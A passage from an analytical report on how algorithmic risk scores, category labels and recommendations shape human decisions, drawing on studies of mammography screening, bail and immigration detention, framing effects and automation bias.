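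People can miss more cases even when they are searching well. Under the flagging rule, a fall in prevalence from 50% to 1% raises the required likelihood ratio 99-fold, and the ideal reviewer in the thousand-claim example misses 36% of the true cases in the low category. The low-prevalence effect does harm when a miss is so serious that the searcher should have kept looking, as people usually believe about bombs and tumours.

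Trained radiologists and American airport screeners also showed the effect in experiments cited by *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, an account of a breast-screening study by one of its researchers, suggests that the rarity of cancer, rather than poor images, may explain roughly half of the cancers radiologists miss. This estimate is loose because the researchers picked the cases specially for the study.

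*Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* offers a less worrying explanation of the laboratory results.

In the experiments this 2007 paper describes, people who rarely saw a target got used to answering "no" quickly, and often realised a moment too late that they had just seen one. When they could correct their last answer, they caught many of these mistakes. Habitual quick answers would better explain the misses of a reviewer who clears hundreds of low-risk claims with one key than those of a reviewer who has to write a reason for each.

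Mistakes of this kind can't fully explain why people miss rare targets, because other remedies have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists several that Wolfe and co-workers tried, including making people answer more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that worked was to insert short bursts in which targets were common and tell people after each answer whether they were right. People then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms, so the bursts seem to have lowered their standard for reporting a target without making them better at telling targets from non-targets.

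In these experiments, people usually learn how rare targets are by searching, while a category label can tell a reviewer before she starts. People in laboratory searches also respond to a cue about how likely the next picture is to contain a target, so the label "low" may affect the reviewer from the first file.

### When rarity makes people less strict

Rarity can also have the opposite effect. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Levari and co-workers in which people sorted items from a continuous range, such as shades between purple and blue, into one of two classes. When one class became rarer and people received no feedback on their answers, they widened that class to include items they would previously have left out.

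A caseworker who reads only low-scoring reports about children might see almost no serious neglect for weeks. If her idea of neglect widened, she would start to flag untidy kitchens. The low-prevalence effect would instead lead her to overlook a serious report when one came.

Feedback seems to determine whether people widen the rare class or become stricter about it. Caruso and colleagues report that when Lyu and co-workers gave people feedback in a sorting task like Levari's, the widening disappeared and people became stricter. This is probably because feedback keeps confirming that "no" is the right answer. Without it, people who keep answering "no" may begin to doubt their idea of what they are looking for.

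The widening is less reliable in tasks that resemble professional work. It was weak when people judged skin lesions without feedback. When they watched for road hazards or looked for abnormal blood cells without feedback, the usual strictness disappeared, but their concepts didn't reliably widen. The blood-cell experiments included both experts and novices. Widening may therefore be a greater risk with loosely defined concepts such as "neglect" or "suspicious" than with a tumour, which is either present or absent.

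Real reviewers tend to get lopsided feedback. An officer who flags a claim may hear later that the investigation found nothing, but if she wrongly clears one, she will probably never know. In a low-prevalence pile, nearly all her feedback is therefore about false alarms, which should make her less willing to flag claims. In an experiment by Kunar and co-workers that Caruso and colleagues cite, feedback that exaggerated people's misses had the reverse effect, making them too ready to report cancer in mammograms even though cancer was rare.

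### A trial that tried to use the effect

In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain that they showed radiologists in the MASAI trial the AI's risk scores partly so that knowing the prevalence would change the radiologists' standard. They hoped this would reduce false alarms among low-risk examinations and misses among high-risk ones, as in the thousand-claim calculation.

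The trial randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to screening with AI or to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each examination. In the AI group, the software scored examinations from 1 to 10, and the hospital's system sorted them into separate worklists for one reader or two. It also flagged the 1% with the highest risk. The table covers the AI group among the first 80,000 women.

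| AI score | Examinations | Recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 examinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 (one reader) | 36,815 | 1.2% | 36 | 1 |
| 10, below the top 1% (two readers) | 2,385 | 9.5% | 72 | 30 |
| Top 1% (two readers) | 490 | 38.6% | 136 | 278 |

Scores of 1 to 7 made up most of the first row, and only 6 of those 30,464 examinations led to a cancer diagnosis. That is about one cancer per 5,000 examinations, a typical year's work for many radiologists in the trial. The recall rates rise steeply with the score, but they would do so even if every radiologist kept the same standard, because the higher groups contain more cancer.

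*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the full results. Screening with AI found 338 cancers, compared with 262 in the ordinary group. False alarms were similar, at 772 with AI and 765 in the ordinary group, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI.

The final analysis followed the women for at least two years to count interval cancers, which screening didn't find and which came to light before the next screening was due. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, found 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the ordinary group. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the result rules out a 20% increase, the most the researchers had decided they would accept. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both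 groups.

MASAI found more cancers with almost no extra false alarms, as the theory predicts for readers who are lenient with the high-score group and strict with the low-score group. But the trial changed several other things. One radiologist instead of two read most examinations. The software marked suspicious areas on examinations scoring 8 or more. These marks may have shown radiologists cancers they would have overlooked under any standard, and might alone account for the whole gain. Radiologists also had instructions to recall women in the top 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, although they recalled only 39% of them.

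A trial could separate these effects by giving every radiologist the same piles and marks but showing the risk scores only to some. MASAI compared the complete package with ordinary screening. It provides strong evidence that a hospital like the one in the trial can use the package safely, but very little evidence about whether the radiologists' standard moved.

The low pile remains the weak point of any such design. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of the trial's software on Norwegian examinations. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but both versions gave it to only about 45% of the interval cancers, which radiologists had failed to find at screening. More than half of the interval cancers would therefore go into the low pile, where one person reads quickly and expects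 to find nothing. Some of them may not have been visible, so a stricter standard would not affect whether they were found.

### Piles sorted by theme

Some software sorts cases by subject instead of risk. The UK government's Consult tool groups free-text answers to public consultations by theme, which saves officials from sorting thousands of them by hand. Themes aren't ranked from low to high, but officials still form expectations about the answers in each group from its theme.

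Suppose the software puts 400 responses under "cost" and 20 of them don't belong there. One of the 20 might mention the price only to say that it doesn't matter. The misplaced responses make up 5% of the pile, and after reading fifty complaints about cost, an official checking for them may well read the next response as another complaint. The flagging rule partly justifies this, because a response in that pile probably is about cost.

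If the reviewer removes 12 of the 20 misfits from the "cost" pile, 98% of what remains belongs there, but the pile still contains only 380 of the 440 responses about cost. The other 60 are in other piles, so she can't discover that they're missing by checking this one more carefully.

Asking officials whether they agree with the software's themes is not a full measure of accuracy. If they saw the theme before they read the response, they may have agreed because the label led them to expect it. A better test would have other officials sort a random sample of responses without seeing the software's themes, then compare the two sets of results. The sample would need to draw from every pile to find the 60 missing responses.

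Sorting consultation responses into themes can change what an official notices, even when the themes are accurate. A single response that identifies a legal flaw in a proposal can matter more than 300 that object to its cost, because a consultation is not a vote. If the software files that response under "general opposition", the label is correct, but the official may still read it as one more objection among hundreds.

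## Framing: the same output as a risk, a description or a recommendation

An organisation chooses how to sort cases and how to word the algorithm's result for each one. The same score could appear on screen as "30% chance of a fault", "70% chance that this claim is correct", "flagged for a possible fault" or "investigate". If reviewers decide differently depending on the message, the wording may have swayed them, or they may have learned something new from it.

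### What counts as framing

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked two groups to choose between the same two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people, but described the outcomes to one group as lives saved and to the other as deaths. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of this group, 72% chose the certain result. The other group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Of this group, 78% chose the gamble.

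Their explanation is that people see outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each additional life matters a little less than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that saving *x* people has a felt value of √*x* and losing *x* people has a felt value of −√*x*. Saving 200 for certain then has a value of 14.1, while a one-third chance of saving 600 has a value of 8.2, so the certain result looks better. Losing 400 for certain has a value of −20, while a two-thirds chance of losing 600 has a value of −16.3, so the gamble looks better.

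*All Frames Are Not Created Equal* (Levin, Schneider and Gaeth, 1998) divides framing into three kinds. Risky-choice framing presents the possible outcomes of a risky choice as gains or as losses. Attribute framing describes one feature of a thing in positive or negative terms, as when minced beef is called "75% lean" or "25% fat". Goal framing stresses either what people gain by acting or what they lose by not acting.

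Attribute framing is probably the most common on a reviewer's screen, because the screen usually describes one case at a time. In the thousand-claim example, an agency could say that 30 in 100 claims in the high category contain a fault, or that 70 in 100 don't. Goal framing can appear in prompts, such as "open this file to recover an overpayment" or "if you leave this file unopened, the overpayment may be lost". Risky-choice framing is rarer, because few screens show a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble. Someone could frame a bail decision this way, though, by presenting detention as a certain loss and release as a small chance of a serious crime.

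Turning a risk into a recommendation doesn't fit any of these kinds, because "30%" and "investigate" aren't equivalent. Whether to investigate at a 30% risk also depends on how bad each type of error is.

### When new wording carries information

One test of whether two messages differ only in framing, rather than information, is whether a reviewer who understands the system could work out each from the other. A 30% chance of a fault means a 70% chance of no fault, so a reviewer who decides differently depending on which figure she reads shows a framing effect. But she can't infer "investigate" from "30%" unless she knows the cut-off for recommending an investigation.

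A reviewer who doesn't know the threshold behind a recommendation may be right to change her mind when she sees it. Suppose she believes a missed fault is twice as bad as a false alarm, so she flags claims with a chance of fault above 33%. Her agency has studied its losses and found that a missed fault is four times as bad, which puts the threshold at 20%. If she saw only the number, she would leave a 30% claim alone. If she also sees the word "investigate", she can correct her view of the costs, although she learns nothing new about the claim.

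Two equivalent messages can suggest different things, which Sher and McKenzie (2006) call information leakage. People are more likely to call a glass half empty if it was full before, so a listener who hears "half empty" has some reason to think it was full. Similarly, a reviewer whose colleague describes a claim as "70% likely to be fine" may reasonably infer that the colleague isn't worried. She has much less reason to infer a lack of concern from software that uses the same wording for every claim.

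### Biased advice as an instruction or a flag

Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, compared an instruction with a description in an online experiment with 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts. Participants read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. The researchers advised them to call the police only if they thought the man might turn violent. The summaries randomly described him as African-American or Caucasian, and either indicated that he was Muslim or didn't mention religion.

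One group received no advice. The others saw a language model's output, worded either as an instruction ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or as a flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"). For about half of them, the researchers had deliberately biased the model to suggest the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men.

The table shows how participants' odds of calling the police differed by the man's race and religion. A value of 1 means no difference. If participants called the police on 30% of Caucasian men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean that they called the police on about 40% of African-American men.

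| Participants and comparison | No advice | Biased instruction | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, African-American against Caucasian | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians, Muslim against religion not mentioned | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Non-experts, African-American against Caucasian | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Non-experts, Muslim against religion not mentioned | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

Only the four values for the biased instruction differ from 1 by more than chance would readily explain. Clinicians were about as susceptible as non-experts.

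The individual comparisons are less certain than the overall pattern. Chance could easily explain the difference between 1.54 and 1.12 among clinicians, based on a rough calculation from the published margins of error. The evidence is much stronger on whether participants followed the model at all. Clinicians' odds of calling the police were 2.8 times as high when the biased model instructed them to do so as when it recommended medical help, but hardly changed when the same model only flagged a risk of violence.

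The flag therefore prevented bias because participants ignored it. Ignoring flags helps when the advice is bad, but non-experts also showed no clear response to flags from the unbiased model. Clinicians did respond to the unbiased model's flags, with odds 1.6 times as high, though the margin of error ranges from almost no effect to more than a doubling. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have noticed that the biased model recommended the police too often. If so, the milder wording left them room to use their judgement. Staff in another office might ignore good flags as well.

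The two wordings also gave participants different information. When the model favoured medical help, participants in the instruction groups saw a recommendation to send it, while those in the flag groups saw nothing. An instruction also implies that the risk is high enough to justify calling the police, whereas a flag leaves participants to decide that. So the experiment compares two practical designs and doesn't isolate a framing effect in the strict sense. Adam told MIT News that presenting advice differently can limit the harm from a biased model but won't necessarily eliminate it.

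### Advice that stays on the record

Reviewers may also treat the same output differently depending on who will see it later. Researchers in Rhode Island tested this with six radiologists, who read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The radiologists worked without AI results in the first session. In the other three, they saw "Normal" or "Abnormal" beside each X-ray and believed this came from an AI program. The researchers had chosen the results themselves and made 12 of them wrong.

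The radiologists were told in one session that the AI's result would be kept in the patient's file, and in another that it would not. In the last session, they were again told that it would be kept, and a box marked the suspicious area on every X-ray labelled "Abnormal". One radiologist saw through the cover story, so the results come from the other five.

| Session | Cancers missed when the AI wrongly showed "Normal" (4 X-rays) | Unneeded scans requested when the AI wrongly showed "Abnormal" (8 X-rays) |
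|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong AI results did far more harm than any change in presentation undid. Still, the radiologists followed the wrong results somewhat more often when they believed a record would be kept in the file. The researchers think this is because agreeing with the AI feels safer when a lawyer could later find a disagreement in the file.

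The evidence for this is thin. Five radiologists and eight X-rays make 40 readings, so the difference between 86.0% and 80.5% is about two readings. By the researchers' test, chance would produce a difference that large about 3% of the time. For missed cancers, the difference between keeping and deleting the result could easily be due to chance. But nobody in the experiment could be sued, and radiologists who face real lawsuits might respond more strongly.

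The box adds information as well as framing, because it shows the radiologist where to look. But it can't have helped directly with the four missed cancers, since X-rays marked "Normal" had no box. The researchers suggest that the boxes saved effort on other X-rays, leaving more attention for these. Practice may also have helped, because the session with boxes always came last.

### When a risk score changes what people care about

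A score without a recommendation can still affect how a reviewer weighs risk against other aims. A judge deciding bail has to consider a defendant's liberty and family as well as the chance of another arrest. If her screen shows only a risk score, she may think mostly about risk.

Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, point out that comparing decisions made with and without a score can't show why they differ. A judge who detains more people after seeing scores may have become less willing to accept risk, or she may have learned that the defendants are riskier than she thought. Green and Chen mention an earlier experiment in which 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. Seeing a risk assessment made those judges more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a better-off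 one, but the experiment couldn't show which explanation was right.

Green and Chen recruited 2,140 Americans through an online work platform. About half considered defendants awaiting trial, and the rest considered applications for government home-improvement loans. In each setting, half of the participants saw a risk estimate from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, without a recommendation. Three-quarters made yes-or-no decisions about 30 people. The others estimated the risk for 40 people but made no decisions. The researchers kept the tasks separate because asking decision-makers to estimate risk would have drawn their attention to it.

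They then averaged the estimates for each defendant or applicant, separately for participants with and without the score, and treated each average as the risk that the decision-makers perceived. If the score only improved people's estimates, two defendants with the same perceived risk should be equally likely to be detained whether or not participants saw a score. If the score also changed people's priorities, the relationship between perceived risk and decisions should change.

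When participants saw a risk score, those deciding on loans were more likely to reject applicants at every level of perceived risk, which reduced government aid by 8.3%. Those deciding on bail reacted more strongly to increases in perceived risk, which raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9% because Black defendants more often had high estimated risks. Both figures come from simulations that compare participants' behaviour with what would have happened if the score had only improved their risk estimates. Government Technology reported that participants did not seem to realise their thinking had shifted.

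The loan result is more convincing than the bail result, which could partly reflect the use of averages. Suppose everyone detains defendants whose risk they put above 50%. Without a score, estimates for one defendant might be spread evenly from 30% to 90%, averaging 60%, and two-thirds of participants would detain him. Estimates for another might run from 10% to 70%, averaging 40%, and one-third would detain him. If a score brought everyone's estimates close to these averages, nearly all participants would detain the first defendant and almost none the second. Participants would appear more sensitive to risk, although nobody had changed their threshold. Closer agreement can't explain the loan result this way, because it would make rejections of low-risk applicants less common, and those rejections became more common.

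None of the participants were judges or loan officers, and none were responsible for real defendants or applicants. Green and Chen argue that the results may still apply to professionals, because laypeople in similar experiments responded to risk scores much as judges did in practice.

### Kentucky before and after the recommendation

Albright's study of bail in Kentucky examines real decisions and comes closest to isolating the effect of a recommendation. Judges could hear risk levels before the law of June 2011. The law added to these levels a recommendation of release without a money payment, which Albright calls lenient bail, but did not change how the levels were calculated.

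Her data cover about 131,000 first bail decisions between March 2011 and June 2013, though her table of main estimates lists 142,466. She rebuilt each defendant's points from the checklist answers, so she could tell that a defendant had 13 points when the judge had heard only "moderate". The same law required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, which would have changed the mix of defendants, so she left those offences out.

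Low- and moderate-risk defendants gained a recommendation in June 2011 and high-risk defendants did not. Albright first compared how decisions changed in the two groups, a method known as difference-in-differences. If both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, any extra change among the low- and moderate-risk defendants is due to the law. Judges gave these defendants lenient bail in 31% of cases before the law, and that share then rose by about 15 percentage points relative to the high-risk group, an increase of roughly half.

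The increase appeared at every score from 0 to 13. At 0 points, it was about 15 percentage points on top of 60%, and at 13 points, about 10 percentage points on top of 18%. The two groups showed no sign of diverging before the law, but the data for that period covered less than three months because Kentucky had revised the checklist in March 2011.

Albright's other method compares defendants just above and just below a cut-off. Someone with 13 points is almost as risky as someone with 14, but only the defendant with 13 points received the recommendation. Judges also heard "moderate" for one and "high" for the other, and about 60% of defendants just above the cut-off had a previous felony conviction, compared with about 40% just below it. Both differences existed before the law too, so subtracting the earlier gap in judges' decisions from the later one should leave the effect of the recommendation.

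The table gives the extra share of defendants who received lenient bail just below each cut-off, in percentage points.

| Cut-off | What changes at the cut-off | Before the law | After the law | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low–moderate | Label only | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| Moderate–high | Label, and after June 2011 also the recommendation | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |

After the law, 16% of defendants with 14 points received lenient bail, so an effect of 6.2 percentage points is an increase of about 40% for a defendant at the margin.

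### How much of the effect came from the label

Before the law, officers and judges could leave the risk level out of the conversation, but afterwards they had to discuss it. Some of the 6.2 points might therefore come from judges hearing "moderate" or "high" for the first time.

Albright used the low–moderate cut-off to estimate how often judges were already using the label before the law. Defendants on both sides of the cut-off received the same recommendation, so a bigger gap between them after the law would suggest that more judges were hearing the label. The gap grew only from 7.9 to 9.9 points. If the label has the same effect whenever a judge hears it, judges were using it in about 80% of cases (7.9/9.9) before the law.

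She could then put limits on the effect of the recommendation. Let *R* be that effect, *L* the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high", and *F* the effect of the difference in felony convictions. The gaps at the moderate–high cut-off are

before the law: 0.8*L* + *F* = 6.5

after the law: *R* + *L* + *F* = 12.7

Subtracting the first line from the second gives *R* = 6.2 − 0.2*L*. If the label had no effect, *R* is 6.2. If the convictions had no effect, *L* is 6.5/0.8, or about 8.1, and *R* is 4.6. The recommendation therefore raised the rate of lenient bail by between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points from a base of 16%. Albright gives this as a 30 to 40% increase.

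The lower limit depends heavily on the 80% figure. If judges had used the risk levels in only half of cases before the law, *R* could be slightly below zero by the same calculation. The 80% comes from less than three months of earlier data, and the limits of 4.6 and 6.2 don't include the ordinary margin of error in any of the gaps. However, the lower limit also assumes that previous felony convictions made no difference to judges, which is hard to believe.

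A simpler check avoids this calculation. Albright looked at defendants accused of misdemeanours who had 0 points, meaning no previous convictions, no missed court dates and no other risk factor on the checklist. The share of them given lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. A judge would have known that these people were low risk without the label, so most of this rise must have another cause, most likely the recommendation.

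Judges also learned from the recommendation what the legislature wanted, so the result is strong evidence about recommendations but weak evidence about framing effects in the strict sense.

### The liability explanation

Albright's explanation, that the recommendation reduced the blame judges could expect for a release that went wrong, depends on several premises.

Albright's model starts from the claim that judges are penalized mainly for mistakes that other people can see. If a released defendant commits a crime, everyone can see that the release went badly, but if a judge keeps a harmless person in jail, nobody can prove that he would have stayed out of trouble. Detention still carries some penalty for the judge in the model, because nobody can prove that it was right either.

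The next premise is that a recommendation moves part of the blame to whoever wrote it, and that judges expect this and care enough about blame for it to affect their decisions. Suppose a judge thinks a defendant has a 50% chance of staying in jail if she demands money. She counts his staying in jail as a loss to her of 1, and a crime after lenient bail as a loss of 5. Demanding money then has an expected loss of 0.5, and lenient bail has an expected loss of 5 times the chance of a crime, so she chooses lenient bail when that chance is below 10%. If the recommendation halves her loss from a crime to 2.5, the limit rises to 20%. A defendant with a 15% chance now gets lenient bail, though her view of how dangerous he is hasn't changed.

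This account predicts more leniency where the recommendation applies and no change for high-risk defendants, and Albright found both. She contrasts it with a theory in which recommendations matter only because they reveal the algorithm's prediction. Under that theory, the recommendations should have changed nothing in Kentucky, because judges could already hear the risk level.

The evidence for the separate premises is mostly anecdotal. Albright cites a report that judges in New York City routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime, and the district attorney faced calls for his removal, partly because the bail didn't fit the man's risk assessment. Albright also cites research by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, who found that judges became harsher after an unrelated local defendant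 was arrested for a violent crime. The arrest gives no information about the next defendant, but it may remind a judge of the consequences she could face for a mistake, or it may just make crime more vivid to her.

Several other explanations fit the Kentucky results about as well. A judge may follow a recommendation from the legislature because she thinks she ought to, even if nobody would blame her for ignoring it. She may also follow it because it is the easiest option in a phone call of a few minutes. Giving a reason for an override took only a few words, but people often stay with defaults that are just as easy to change.

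The recommendation may also have taught judges something about risk. Before the law, they heard "moderate" without a percentage, so a judge might have imagined that moderate-risk defendants were quite dangerous. A recommendation to release them implies that someone with access to the data considered them safe enough. Albright's model doesn't include this possibility, because it assumes that the recommendation reveals only the risk level. This explanation is less plausible for defendants with 0 points, whom judges must already have considered safe.

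A study of sentencing guidelines by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, which Albright describes, has the same difficulty. They used cases in which someone had miscalculated the recommended sentence, and found that the mistaken recommendations changed the sentences judges gave. A calculation error can't reflect anything real about the offender, so the recommendation itself must have mattered. But the judges may have followed it to avoid blame, out of respect for the guidelines, or because they took it as a sign of how serious the offence was.

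To separate blame from the other explanations, a researcher would need to vary how much blame judges face while keeping the recommendation the same. For example, if the effect were larger among judges about to stand for re-election than among those who had just won, respect for the legislature would not explain it well. The experiment in Rhode Island varied the record in this way, but it was small and had no real consequences for the radiologists.

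If a system recommended the harsher option, blame would push judges the other way, towards detention.

### When immigration officers lost the option to release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement changed its recommendations in that harsher direction. Its officers decide whether to detain or release immigrants awaiting a deportation decision. *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020) describes the software that has advised them since 2013. It rates each person's risk to public safety and risk of fleeing as low, medium or high, then turns the two ratings into a recommendation. The officer agrees or gives reasons for disagreeing, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

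The software originally had four possible recommendations: detain without bond, detain with the option of bond, release, or leave the decision to a supervisor. According to a court declaration published by NYCLU (2020), a civil liberties group in New York, the bond recommendation was removed in about February 2015 and the release recommendation in about June 2017. After that, the software could not recommend release even for someone rated low on both risks.

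Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, compared decisions shortly before and after the change on 5 June 2017. The share of people ICE released, outright or on bond, fell from around 10% to around 5%. The software now recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten, but officers disagreed with that recommendation only slightly more often than before. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release.

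ICE changed several things at once. It altered how the software scored the risk of fleeing, and it made the software refer cases to supervisors two-thirds less often. Hausman writes that he can't measure how much of the fall of about half came from the scores and how much from the recommendations. The fall may therefore not be simply the reverse of the rise in Kentucky, where adding a recommendation for leniency made decisions more lenient.

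Officers may also have taken the change as a sign of what their superiors wanted. According to Defense One (2018), the Department of Homeland Security said it removed the release recommendation to bring ICE's procedures closer to an executive order on immigration enforcement. An officer who noticed that "release" had disappeared could have concluded that the agency no longer wanted releases, and might then have detained more people even if the software had produced no output about their cases.

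Koulish and Evans add evidence that policy was shifting before the software changed. In their New York data, officers began to disagree with the software's recommendations in February 2017, soon after President Trump took office and four months before the software changed. This makes it harder to treat the software as the source of the stricter policy. It doesn't by itself undermine Hausman's result, because a gradual change since February would not produce a sudden drop on 5 June.

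ICE officers also work under very different conditions from judges. Hausman reports that before the change, they overrode well over half of the recommendations to release but almost none of the recommendations to detain. He suggests that this may reflect their lack of independence. An officer who wanted to release someone against the software's advice had to persuade the supervisor who would review the decision, whereas a Kentucky judge only had to give a reason over the telephone. So an officer could have good reason to follow the recommendation even if no released immigrant ever caused a scandal.

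Officers and the software could also agree because the agency adjusted the software to match its staff's decisions. A low rate of disagreement would then partly measure how closely the software was fitted to those decisions. Koulish and Evans report that ICE revised the scoring in December 2013 to accommodate disagreements between the software's recommendations and supervisors' final decisions.

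## Automation bias: what it is, how it is measured and what causes it

ICE officers almost never overrode a recommendation to detain, but this doesn't show that the software swayed them, since they might have detained the same people without it. To find automation bias, a researcher needs to know how reviewers decide cases the software gets wrong, and how they decide the same cases without it.

### Errors of commission and omission

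Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, distinguish two errors people make with imperfect machines. An error of commission is following a wrong instruction or warning, either without checking it or despite better information that contradicts it. For example, a benefits officer might stop a payment because software wrongly flagged the claim. An error of omission is missing a problem because the machine failed to report it, as when the officer accepts a forged invoice because the software put the claim in the low category.

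Skitka describes the experiment in *Automation*, her report on this research for NASA. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched a set of gauges and a map. They had to press a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on the map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and which button to press. The researchers told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

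Each student faced 100 events. The aid gave no instruction for 6 of them and a wrong instruction for another 6. The table shows the average number of correct responses.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Aid was right (88) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid was silent (6) | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid was wrong (6) | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3%. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six. Skitka gives no comparison figure for the wrong instructions because students without the aid didn't receive them. Judging by the totals, however, they got nearly all of those six events right.

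Over all 100 events, the students gave more correct responses with the aid than without it. The published article's abstract emphasises that people without the aid did better, which is true of the 12 events where the aid failed. With the aid, there were about 13 more correct responses per 100 events when it was right and about 52 fewer per 100 when it failed. At those rates, the students would have done better with the aid as long as it failed at fewer than about one event in five, though people might well rely less on an aid that failed that often.

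The students could also check the aid against instruments that were always right. A benefits officer seldom has such a reliable reference, so if her reading of a file conflicts with the software's, either could be wrong.

### Why agreement proves nothing

The basic measure of automation bias is the error rate with wrong advice minus the error rate on the same cases without advice. For missed events in Skitka's experiment, it is 41% minus 3%, or 38 percentage points. The subtraction matters because cases that a machine gets wrong are often difficult for people too. If reviewers would get 30% of such cases wrong on their own and get 45% wrong with wrong advice, the advice accounts for 15 points.

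If there are more than two possible answers, the researcher should also check whether the reviewer's wrong answer matches the software's. A reviewer who rates a low-risk case "high" when the software wrongly rated it "medium" has made an error, but she hasn't followed the software.

Offices more often measure how frequently reviewers agree with the algorithm. Suppose a reviewer and an algorithm judge cases independently, and each is right 97% of the time. They will agree in about 94% of cases. A second reviewer accepts the algorithm's answer in 80% of cases without reading them, and judges the rest herself but is right in only 70% of those. She also agrees with the algorithm about 94% of the time.

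Agreement between reviewers is weak evidence that they are right if they have all seen the same output. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about annotation in which people check labels suggested by software. Studies that report high-quality annotation often rely on agreement between annotators, but the same wrong suggestion can lead them all to make the same mistake.

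The measure includes only cases where the machine was wrong, so it reflects the harm from following the machine but not the benefit. Even the ideal decision-maker described by Guo and colleagues would show some automation bias by this measure. To judge whether people rely on a machine too much, a researcher also needs their results when it was right, as in the first row of Skitka's table.

### Stricter reviewers and worse reviewers

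A reviewer who makes more errors of one kind when using a machine may make fewer of the other kind. Suppose the reviewer in the thousand-claim example, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, starts to use software that flags very few claims. Her decisions could change in either of these ways.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Without the software | 80% | 90% |
| With it, if she becomes stricter | 70% | 94.5% |
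| With it, if she becomes less accurate | 70% | 80% |

In the second row she has moved her operating point towards the software's. If she reads all 1,000 claims, she misses 5 more true cases but wrongly flags about 43 fewer harmless claims. That is an improvement if a miss is less than about 8.6 times as bad as a false alarm. In the third row she makes more errors of both kinds, which is worse however bad a miss is relative to a false alarm.

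If a study reports only missed cases, readers can't tell these two changes apart. In the Karolinska study, the large fall in false alarms suggested a change in strictness.

### Anchoring and the COMPAS experiments

Anchoring can occur without a machine, and even with a number that carries no information. In an experiment by Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006), judges threw a pair of rigged dice before sentencing a shoplifter. Those who threw a low number gave an average of five months, and those who threw a high number gave an average of eight. A risk score usually carries information, so a reviewer who moves towards it may be anchoring or may be learning from the score.

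Two groups of researchers reached opposite conclusions about whether risk scores for defendants act as anchors. In one experiment, online workers read short profiles of 40 real defendants and rated each one's risk of reoffending. Half saw scores from COMPAS, an American risk-assessment program, lowered by up to three points, and half saw them raised by up to three. The average ratings were 3.88 with the lowered scores and 5.96 with the raised ones, and the researchers concluded that the scores had acted as anchors. Fogliato and colleagues (2021), however, found that the participants in their experiment did not anchor on a risk tool's predictions.

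The first result shows influence, but not necessarily bias. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, participants without scores predicted correctly 54% of the time, while COMPAS was right 65% of the time. People who gave its score some weight were therefore using the better predictor, and they couldn't have known that the score had been altered. But people don't seem to use the scores well. A separate group that saw the genuine scores was right 51% of the time, no better than participants without them.

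To separate anchoring from learning, a researcher could show one group the score before they form an opinion and another group the same score afterwards. If both groups end up with the same estimates, the score hasn't worked as an anchor, even if it had a large influence on both groups.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 experiment in which radiologists saw an AI's suggestion either before or after giving their own reading. Six breast radiologists at a hospital in Milan read 200 mammograms, and the researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's suggested categories by one step. When the radiologists saw the AI's suggestion first, they followed it in 65 of 180 altered cases (36.1%). When they gave their own reading first, they switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one in 61 of 180 (33.9%). The researchers called the first result automation bias and the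 second anchoring, although an anchor usually comes before the estimate.

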